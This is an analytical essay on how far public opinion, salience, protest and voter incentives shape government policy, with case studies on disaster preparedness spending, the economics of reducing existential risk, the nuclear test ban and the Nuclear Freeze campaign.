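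Parliamentary governments normally control the legislature, but they do not seem to respond to public opinion more readily than the American government does. *Party Government and Policy Responsiveness* (Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen, 2018) followed 306 issues, 102 each from Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, for up to four years after a poll had asked about them. Other things being equal, an increase in public support from 50% to 60% raised the chance of policy change by 2.1 percentage points. The same model implies an increase of about ten points if support rises from 50% to 90%, which is close to the thirteen-point gap between narrow and overwhelming majorities in the American data. On these figures, a campaign that spent years winning over another tenth of the population would have made policy change only slightly more likely.

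Other circumstances mattered more. The odds of change were about two and a half times higher if a bill or cabinet decision already existed at the time of the poll. This was true of only 51 of the 306 issues, so most of the polls asked about something the government had not yet proposed. Issues with twice as much newspaper coverage had a 40% higher chance of change. In the German data, which recorded what each party had said about the specific proposal, government support strongly predicted change and public support had no detectable effect.

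Toshkov and colleagues sensibly suggest that the German result arises because parties consider popularity when they choose their positions. If so, public opinion has its effect when parties decide what to promise, and a model that holds party positions constant won't capture it. They also found signs that public support matters more when a proposal runs against the government's own leanings, though the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. That would make sense, because a government that already wants to limit AI needs less encouragement from voters than one that doesn't.

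### Budgets and the public thermostat

Yes-or-no proposals are a hard test of democratic influence, because a government that moves halfway towards the public may still count as having done nothing. Budgets are easier to study because governments can adjust them slightly every year, so researchers can track how opinion and spending respond to each other.

Christopher Wlezien described this process in 1995 by comparing the public to a thermostat. A thermostat doesn't measure how much fuel the boiler burns. It compares the temperature of the room with the setting and calls for more heat or less. Wlezien's equation is:

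R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they get, and R, their *relative preference*, is how much more or less they want than they get. Few people could say how many billions the government should spend on defence, so pollsters seldom ask for P*. They ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, which is a question about R.

Suppose the average citizen wants the government to spend $10 billion a year preparing for pandemics (P*), but it spends $6 billion. The gap, R, is $4 billion, and many people say that spending is too low. If the government increases spending to $9 billion, R falls to $1 billion and fewer people ask for more, although nobody has become less worried about pandemics. If a new outbreak then raises P* to $14 billion, R rises to $5 billion and many people again say that spending is too low.

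If the model is right, spending should rise after R rises, and R should fall after spending rises. Soroka and Wlezien have found evidence of both, though not in every area of policy. The second result makes it hard to argue that governments simply lead the public, because if ministers were talking people into their policies, more spending should make people want more of it. The evidence still isn't conclusive, since the government and the public may both be reacting to the same event, such as a war.

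The thermostatic effect also changes how polls should be interpreted. If the share of people who want more spending on pandemics falls by half, the public may have lost interest or may have got the spending it wanted. An advocate has to check the budget to tell which.

For extinction risks, the weak point is P. People can only react to spending that they know about, and most have little idea what their government does about engineered viruses or runaway AI. In the intern's survey from 2018, the priority that people wanted the government to give to preventing extinction was 3.7 points higher, out of 10, than the priority they thought it gave. This gap is a version of R, but it depends on a guess. If the government doubled its efforts and nobody noticed, the gap would stay at 3.7, and officials who relied on polls would never learn that they had done enough. (Nor would they have much reason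 to expect votes for it.)

The model also suits policies that a government can adjust by degrees. A government can raise a research budget by 5% and see whether people are satisfied, but it can't partly take a missile off hair-trigger alert.

### Quiet and loud politics

Few voters follow most government decisions. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called such decisions *quiet politics* in a 2011 book about the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. He argued that company managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians relied on their expertise, journalists largely deferred to them and voters weren't paying attention. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about votes and the managers' advantage shrank. Gilens and Page credit an older version of the idea to E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens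 when a conflict involves few people and gets little notice.

Quiet politics doesn't always favour business. If no industry has a reason to oppose monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, a few respected biologists may get it funded without any public demand. Business is more likely to prevail on rules that would cost AI companies money, because the best-informed people in those discussions often work for the companies.

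Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns argue that public opinion shapes policy mainly when an issue is salient *and* most people agree on what to do, which they call "loud politics". They draw on their work on education reform in Western Europe, including a representative survey in eight countries. When an issue is salient but people disagree, which they call "loud but noisy" politics, the public can force it on to the agenda, but the governing parties choose what to do about it.

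Their survey also shows that support for a policy can fall sharply when people are told how it would be funded. Spending more on education had the support of 72% of respondents, but only 48% supported it when the question said that higher taxes would pay for it. Support was 41% if it meant more public debt and 25% if it meant cuts to other parts of the welfare state, even though education is about as popular as any cause in politics. Support for preventing extinction has seldom been tested in this way.

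By this standard, American opinion on AI in autumn 2026 was loud but noisy, since most people wanted more caution but disagreed on whether to stop development or slow it.

It is unclear whether salience strengthens the effect of public opinion. The 2003 review found that it does. Toshkov and colleagues found that newspaper coverage made policy change more likely, but found no sign that it made governments pay more attention to what the public wanted. One possible explanation is that coverage pushes governments to act without making it clear what they should do.

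The measures may also be flawed. Toshkov and colleagues counted articles in one national newspaper per country, in the month before and the month after each poll. This count will include coverage of a quarrel between two ministers that few readers care about, and it may miss an issue that would change people's votes. Page and Shapiro's "don't know" answers have the opposite problem, because they don't measure whether an official has any reason to notice.

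### What officials think the public wants

Officials can't respond to public opinion they are unaware of, and they often misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their estimates of local opinion with what people in their districts believed. Politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were. Broockman and Skovron suggest this is partly because Republican voters were especially likely to contact their representatives. Some of the apparent error may come from the polls, but random polling errors wouldn't all be in the same direction.

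Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar mistakes among senior congressional staff, who advise members on how to vote. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were worse at judging what their constituents wanted. Staff in general also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions. This gives organised groups a second kind of influence, besides lobbying. A legislator who hears from AI companies far more often than from worried voters may sincerely believe that her district opposes regulation.

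Legislators sometimes vote differently when they learn what their constituents want. During a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people across the state about a spending proposal from the governor. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen group of legislators and not to the rest. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the group was chosen at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of polls with laws. But the experiment covered only one proposal, in a small legislature whose members had no salary and few staff. A U.S. senator with her own pollster would probably learn less from being sent poll results. The spending proposal was also about to come to a vote, so the legislators could act on what they had learned.

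Governments sometimes ask the public directly for its views. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations on AI in three countries. The Australian government consulted on a discussion paper about responsible AI, an American agency on companies releasing the trained parameters of powerful models, and Colombia's science ministry on a plan it was drafting for adopting AI ethically.

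Very few people answered, and those who did were not typical citizens. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academia. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the published submissions, and companies, universities and other organisations sent most of the rest. Individuals made up 74% of the American respondents, but people who write to a federal agency about model parameters are hardly representative of the country. Anonymous respondents there argued strongly for open-source AI, a subject on which most Americans probably have no opinion. Officials would have learned more about how worried the public was from one decent poll.

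Aaronson and Moreno conclude that policymakers aren't listening, because the three governments did little to publicise the consultations and seemed unresponsive to the comments. The lack of publicity is well supported, but unresponsiveness is harder to establish, since an official may change a draft after reading a good comment and never say so. Consultations are also meant to collect arguments and expertise, so one letter from an engineer who has spotted a loophole may be more useful than a thousand expressions of concern. This makes them a poor channel for the general public's fear of extinction, because people mostly express that fear as concern rather than as arguments or expertise.

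### The conditions for influence

Public support seems most likely to change policy when a specific proposal already exists and organised groups are not united against it. The evidence is strongest for these two conditions, and advocates for reducing existential risk can influence both without changing anyone's views on extinction. They can draft bills and look for measures that no powerful industry has a reason to oppose.

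Public attention probably matters too, but mainly because it gets officials to make a decision. To influence what they decide, the public also has to agree on a direction, and still agree after learning what it would cost. "Do more about AI" doesn't meet this standard, because it leaves officials free to choose the mildest measure available. "Require an independent safety test before release" comes closer, especially if pollsters tell respondents who would pay for the test.

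When a policy decision is about how much to spend, people only need to know roughly what the government is spending and whether they want more, without agreeing on a figure. Pandemic budgets should therefore respond to public opinion more easily than missile policy, but only if somebody makes the spending visible.

Finally, the officials making the decision need to hear what their own constituents think, preferably shortly before a vote. A national poll showing that most Americans fear AI gives a legislator from New Mexico little reason to believe that her district does. Protests and district surveys can both make constituents' feelings harder to miss, but a survey is more likely to show her what people who don't protest want.

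## Do voters reward governments for preventing disasters?

American presidents gain votes by sending money after a natural disaster, but apparently not by preparing for one. Yet most Americans tell pollsters that they like preparation at least as much as relief. This mismatch matters for existential risk because relief is impossible after extinction, so all useful spending has to come beforehand. If that spending works, voters don't see the disaster it prevented.

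### Votes for relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they added up what the government had spent in the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers with ruined crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They also recorded how much damage natural disasters had caused.

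Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because simply comparing different counties would be misleading. The Florida coast, for example, differs from rural Nebraska in much more than its hurricanes. They also adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. This method, called fixed effects, let them test whether a county that got more money than usual also voted for the president's party more than usual.

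Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Given the margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending is unlikely to have gained the party more than about 0.12 points.

The federal government, like voters, favored relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion a year in damage. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly related to terrorism.

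Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief spending on public work, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may therefore like receiving money rather than prefer relief to preparation. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this properly, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. The distinction makes little practical difference for existential risk, since vaccine stockpiles and AI safety tests don't pay individuals directly.

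Voter impatience doesn't explain the result well. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, and relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending saves about $15 in later damage. They found that when a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1% higher, its damage in the current cycle was 0.105% lower. Across the country, damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over the two earlier cycles averaged $670 million. Spending 1% more, or $6.7 million, would therefore reduce damage in the current cycle by $49.4 million, which is $7.37 per dollar spent.

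That covers only one cycle, but a levee lasts longer, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that preparedness wears out at 6% a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which together reduce the savings by about a third every four years. They applied the reduction to the first cycle too, so the savings are $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

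Other researchers often repeat the $15 without its margin of error. The uncertainty in the 0.105% alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and if a government deals with its most dangerous rivers first, the next dollar will save less than the last one did. A policy brief, 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, gives a range of $4 to $15, though the top of that range may be Healy and Malhotra's number. Even at $3, preparedness is a good investment, but presidents had no electoral reason to make it.

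### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied election results and concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Researchers who asked people directly for their opinions reached a different conclusion.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, which Bechtel and Mannino emphasise is significantly less than half. The federal government gave it 3% between 1985 and 2010, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university's summary of the study. The 48% looks more like strong support when compared with that 3%, but people with no opinion would probably also choose a split near the middle if they had to divide money between two good causes.

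Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, also found the public equally interested in disaster preparedness and relief. They told people how much their state spent on each, along with the national average and the cost of past disasters. On average, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each. This is strong support for preparedness, but it leaves the ratio between the two budgets unchanged. People who saw the real figures seem to have used them as a starting point for their answers.

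The best evidence that the public supports disaster prevention comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after Covid-19 had faded from the news. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Prevention was still well ahead in 2023. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government also preferred prevention.

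Respondents don't seem to have made up these answers on the spot. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before any mention of prevention or relief, 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Arguments for the other side reduced support for prevention and relief by similar, modest amounts.

The survey's wording favoured prevention, though. It defined prevention as the government spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster". No government can prevent a hurricane, and most preparedness spending only limits the damage. Respondents choosing between preventing a disaster and cleaning up after one may have assumed prevention would work.

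Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to re-elect an imaginary governor. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had left spending unchanged. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. This is almost the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

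To check whether people act on these views, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters in general elections, and 82% passed, compared with 75% of such measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the disaster measures below 75%. The results show that people will pay for flood defences when asked to on a ballot, which is a much easier test than whether they vote for candidates who favour prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a university article from March 2026, presents the referendums as proof that Americans vote for such candidates, although a referendum has no candidates.

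### How a popular policy can win no votes

The surveys and the election results can both be right. Suppose that 69% of a county's voters favour prevention, that 3% of those voters have heard that the government reinforced their levee, and that 5% of those who heard switch their vote to the president's party because of it. The party would gain about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for Healy and Malhotra to have detected. By contrast, everyone in the experiment with the governor had just read about the spending and had almost nothing else to judge the governor by.

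The 3% is invented, but there are good reasons to think few voters know what their government has done to prepare for disasters. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage. Voters who lack this knowledge also rely on party loyalty. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats were confident in the federal government's readiness for disasters. Both groups were judging the same government, so most of that difference can't come from knowledge of its preparations.

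A programme from the 1990s suggests that publicity might help governments win votes for disaster prevention. Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the government chose the communities, which may have differed from others in other ways.

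Officials may also neglect prevention because they misread voters. State legislators in the study by Anderson and colleagues believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, and said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness. People who have lost their houses also probably press legislators for relief more persistently than people whose houses might flood in 2040 press for prevention. If Gilens was right in his earlier work, majority support for prevention may do little to offset that pressure.

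Voters can punish a legislator for acting on a long-term danger. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress whose districts had suffered a hurricane supported more environmental regulation in the following year and did worse in the next elections. Most of them held safe seats and could lose votes without losing office. Environmental regulation divides American voters far more than flood defences do, so the penalty may not apply to all prevention. Voters might or might not punish support for limits on AI development.

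### When the disaster has never happened

Natural disasters sometimes lead voters to demand prevention. Engineers had called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, even though most of the work wouldn't protect the county.

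Public interest in disaster protection rarely lasts. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern, though the second question allowed one answer rather than two, so the real fall was probably smaller. Something similar had happened forty years earlier, when Hurricane Betsy led the federal government to start improving the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

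Extinction can't prompt even that brief interest. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons". People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. They also become numb as the death toll grows, so eight billion deaths don't feel eight thousand times worse than a million. And no court or electorate would survive an extinction to punish the people responsible, so the prospect of punishment deters them less.

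It is uncertain how much the lack of past examples of extinction matters. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who hadn't, whether exposure was measured by respondents' own reports or by official records of damage in their county. Healy and Malhotra likewise found that a county's disaster losses had no significant effect on the preparedness money it received. Most floods don't get politicians to prepare for the next one, but Katrina did, probably because the whole country watched it for weeks. For extinction, the lack of a rare event that everyone sees at the same time therefore matters more than the lack of victims' experience.

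Fear of blame still gives governments some reason to reduce existential risk, because many of the same measures protect against smaller catastrophes that voters would survive. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would leave many angry voters, so a government that fears them has reason to improve vaccines and protective equipment, which would also help against a worse pandemic.

The American judge Richard Posner, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, pointed to politicians' short terms of office. Shulman and Thornley's figures illustrate how poorly a four-year term matches these risks. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade. That is about 0.75% per presidential term. If their package of precautions lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points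 per decade, it will prevent a catastrophe in roughly one term out of 2,500, and even then nobody will know that it did.

But longer terms alone wouldn't solve the problem. Voters ignored even projects a president had started and finished before the election, so a president with ten years in office might have no more reason to prepare for disasters than one with four.

### What people would pay for their own safety

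Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending far more on prevention by appealing only to voters' self-interest. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these three catastrophes in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The value they put on a life comes mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $700 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death that year, 10,000 of them together receive $7 million for risks that will kill one of them on average. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. The package would lower each American's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade.

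About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only those years lowers the package's value from $646 billion to about $517 billion, still more than its $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley also estimate that the benefits would be over twenty times the cost under less cautious assumptions, in which the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the government uses a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

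Their calculation for pandemics no worse than Covid-19 does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than they expect the pandemic measures in the package to cost. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, so a reduction of this size means preventing only one in five.

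The method also limits how much a government should spend. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans, or around 4% of the country's output each year for ten years. The version of longtermism that Shulman and Thornley call democratically unacceptable has no comparable limit. If the catastrophes would end humanity, a government that counted 1,000 future lives for each present one, which is few by longtermist standards, could justify spending about $650 trillion on the same 0.1-point reduction. That is more than twenty years of American output. The government would also have reason to pay scientists to abandon any technology that carried even a tiny existential risk, and voters would lose any cures that technology might have brought.

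### Objections to the willingness-to-pay argument

People may value tiny risks differently from the risks they face at work. Posner thought that as a risk shrinks, the amount people will pay to avoid it shrinks faster, until they would accept a minuscule risk without compensation. He therefore valued a life at only $50,000 when he considered the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The article argues that this builds people's irrationality into the analysis, and recommends the usual $5 million per life.

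Whether Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost depends on the dollar value placed on a life. At $5 million per life, its benefits come to about $460 billion, which exceeds the cost. At Posner's $50,000, they come to less than $5 billion, which does not. But Posner meant his figure for a far smaller risk. Cutting someone's chance of death by 1 in 1,800 over a decade is equivalent to cutting it by 1 in 18,000 a year, not much below the 1 in 10,000 that economists often use to value lives. His objection is therefore stronger against spending to reduce the risk from particle accelerators than against spending to reduce the risk from pandemics.

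Voters' preferences also respond only weakly to costs and benefits. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, and told different people that it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 63 to 68 on a scale of 10 to 100. Telling people about large benefits helped only a little more. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion moved only about $5 million of the $100 million they were dividing from relief to preparedness. An advocate who announces that a measure's benefits are twenty times its costs should expect a similarly muted reaction.

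Basing spending on willingness to pay can also lead to sums that voters would reject. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI brings either lasting prosperity or extinction. It finds that a planner acting for the population would give up at least 70% of everyone's consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Under some other assumptions about people's preferences, the planner would give up almost everything, or would rather not build the AI at all. Shulman and Thornley's moderate sums therefore depend partly on considering small reductions in moderate risks. If AI carries a 10% risk of extinction in the near future, ordinary self-interest could justify sacrifices almost as unpopular as those of strong longtermism.

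The more serious problem is that a good return doesn't win votes. Flood defences repaid their cost many times over and protected living voters from a familiar danger, yet presidents gained no votes from them. An argument based on roofers' wages is more likely to persuade a civil servant who has to justify a budget than a voter or a senator.

Shulman and Thornley need only show that voters would *tolerate* the spending, which is easier than getting them to demand it. Healy and Malhotra's results offer some support, since presidents did not clearly lose votes by preparing for disasters. But those presidents spent roughly 50 cents per American per year, while Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $120. Voters who didn't notice the first sum might well notice the second, especially in their taxes. Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, told Georgia Tech that a backlash is unlikely if the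 spending isn't wasteful, has the support of both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. It would be hard for a programme costing $40 billion a year to meet all those conditions for a decade.

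## Did public fear of nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics change policy and budgets?

In 1983 about 72% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but their government never negotiated one. Few people worry much about asteroids, yet NASA's annual budget for finding and deflecting them rose from under $4 million in 2009 to $157 million in 2019. After Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress refused most of the money the White House wanted to prepare for the next pandemic.

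Public fear influenced governments in some of these cases, most clearly when it pushed reluctant presidents into arms talks. It had much less influence on what the talks produced and little visible influence on the asteroid budget.

### Fallout and the test ban

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive dust around the world, and some of it reached children through cows' milk. People protested against testing in the United States and abroad. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for Peace". Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that the protests made Eisenhower's administration accept that arms talks had to give priority to a test ban. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

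Protest wasn't the only cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the leaders of both superpowers, who also wanted to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. After the treaty, fallout largely stopped, but the arms race continued. The treaty left out underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before.

This is roughly what we would expect if people mainly feared the fallout. A mother could worry about radioactive milk without thinking nuclear war was likely, because her children were already drinking it. The test ban is therefore better evidence that governments respond to fear of a present health danger than that they respond to fear of extinction.

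### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s was about nuclear war itself. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop on its own. The historian Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them the great majority of Americans would support stopping if the Soviet Union had to stop too.

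The Freeze campaign's organisers worked hard to look mainstream. They turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to house the campaign and set up their headquarters in St Louis instead. By mid-1982 the Freeze was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. On 12 June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn voters in ten states considered freeze resolutions and approved nine. Together with the local votes, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. Eleven polls in 1982 and 1983 found similar levels of support, with an average of 72% in favour and 20% against in 1983.

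The nuclear freeze proposal had most of what seems to help public opinion influence policy. It was specific, most people supported it, and many members of Congress could see how their constituents had voted on it. But its main opponent was the government. Reagan's officials formed a group with members from the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Defense, and its chairman told members to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, although the FBI had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

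The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. Even if both chambers had passed a resolution, it could only have urged the president to negotiate a freeze, and the Soviet government would still have had to agree to it.

Reagan then won re-election in 1984 with 59% of the vote, against a Democrat whose party platform included the freeze. If 72% of voters still supported the freeze, at least 31% both supported it and voted for Reagan, who had opposed it. They may have liked his economic record or distrusted his opponent. Press coverage of the Freeze had already fallen sharply after 1983, and the movement shrank in the second half of the decade.

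### What the Freeze did to Reagan

Wittner nevertheless considers the Freeze a success, because Reagan changed his language and then his policy. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He found a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and their 1987 treaty abolished both countries' land-based medium-range missiles.

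The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a later history of the campaign, also describes an administration that publicly attacked the movement while privately accepting the need to accommodate it. Members of Congress, under pressure from constituents who supported the freeze, demanded progress on arms control. Some of the pressure continued after the rallies ended. The Los Angeles Times' 1987 article *Peace Community Is Now a Force* credits the movement with five arms control measures that the House approved two years after Reagan's re-election.

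Protesters in West Germany or the Netherlands probably had more to do with the "zero option", one of Wittner's examples, than the American freeze campaign did. This was Reagan's offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. The Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Wittner lists it among the results of protests in Europe and the United States. But Reagan announced it in November 1981, four months before the freeze resolution reached Congress and seven months before the New York rally. In a passage that History News Network quotes, Reagan said the offer "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where the new missiles were due to arrive.

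The offer may not have been sincere either. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse, since it would have had to remove 1,100 missiles in return for a promise about missiles the United States hadn't built yet. A refusal would have made it easier to go ahead with the American missiles. But Gorbachev accepted much the same terms six years later, and the offer that public pressure had helped to produce became a treaty.

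Knopf, who took part in the Freeze as a student, makes a narrower claim than Wittner. He argues that Reagan's administration wanted to finish building a new generation of weapons before negotiating with the Soviet Union, but pressure from the movement led it to start talks earlier and hurry to prepare its own proposals. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) also includes a statistical analysis of the Cold War, which found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

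Other historians give the credit to Reagan himself. Paul Lettow, for example, portrays him as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan's remark to his secretary of state supports both views. He mentioned arms control as a political issue, which suggests he felt pressure, but he also raised abolition, which went far beyond what the Freeze had asked for. Knopf thinks the movement may have brought out anti-nuclear views Reagan already held.

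Gorbachev's decisions are harder to explain by American public opinion. He told *The Washington Post* in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, though he may have said so to appeal to American readers. But he also often met leaders of the Western movement and, according to Wittner, followed their advice when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States.

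The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank critical of disarmament campaigns, argues that these campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Soviet citizens couldn't hold a million-person protest against Soviet missiles. Forsberg partly addressed this problem by asking both countries to stop, but the public pressure to reach an agreement still fell mainly on the United States.

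Knopf's version fits the record best. Public pressure can explain why Reagan started arms talks earlier and softened his language about nuclear war, but not why the major agreement came in 1987 rather than in 1983, when the movement was far larger. Between those years the Soviet leadership changed, which American voters had no say in.

### Does protest make public opinion count?

The Freeze is a single case, so it can't show how often protest changes policy. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) compared three American movements between 1975 and 1995, using protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of *The New York Times*. One was the antinuclear movement, which campaigned against nuclear power stations. Giugni counted the Freeze as part of another, the peace movement.

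Giugni tested whether protests, alone or combined with public opinion and supportive statements from politicians, were followed by policy changes a year later. The coefficients work roughly like correlations, with 0 meaning no relationship. Bold figures are statistically significant by his test, which allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Change in the following year | What the movement wanted | Protest alone | Protest and politicians' support | Protest and public opinion | All three |
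|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on the environment | Rise | 0.02 | **0.48** | 0.17 | **0.66** |
| Nuclear share of electricity | Fall | −0.31 | −0.29 | **−0.49** | **−0.44** |
| Defence spending | Fall | **0.45** | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Environmental protests alone had practically no relationship with spending, but spending tended to rise after years in which protest, public support and politicians' support were all high. Protests against nuclear power seem to have worked only when the public agreed. The peace movement showed no success in cutting defence spending, which tended to rise after years with more protests. Reagan's military build-up probably provoked the protests, since marches against missiles are unlikely to have made Congress buy more of them.

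Giugni concludes that movements have at best a moderate effect, and that they need allies or public opinion on their side at the same time. He expects foreign policy to be especially hard to change because other countries limit what a government can do.

His evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. He had at most twenty yearly observations for each test, too few to control for anything else. Of the 51 coefficients in the article, 13 passed his significance test, but about five would have passed by chance, and four of the 13 went against what the movements wanted. He also multiplied the numbers for protest, opinion and politicians' support without including each of them separately, so a high combined figure could come mostly from politicians' support, with protest adding little.

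Defence spending is also a poor measure of the Freeze movement's influence, because the movement sought a treaty and not necessarily a smaller budget. Giugni did find that politicians made more pro-peace statements in the year after more peace protests (0.45). Knopf similarly found that protest got arms control discussed but didn't determine what the treaties contained.

The sociologist Jon Agnone found a clearer effect in environmental law. University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports his early results on 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. Each protest in a given year increased the number of bills passed by about 2.2%. Public opinion had little effect by itself, and Agnone argued that politicians responded to it only when protests drew their attention. Elections and party control mattered far more than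 any single protest. A bill was over 200% more likely to pass in a congressional election year and 75% more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both chambers.

Agnone's 2007 article extended the period to 1998, and the effect of each protest fell to 1.2%. Many people who cite this figure have an interest in protest working. Climate Emergency Fund, which supports climate campaigns, repeats it in *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), and Grist's *Where does our power originate* uses it to urge environmentalists to protest. According to Grist, the 2007 article also found that public opinion had some influence of its own, though less than protest, and that each strengthened the other.

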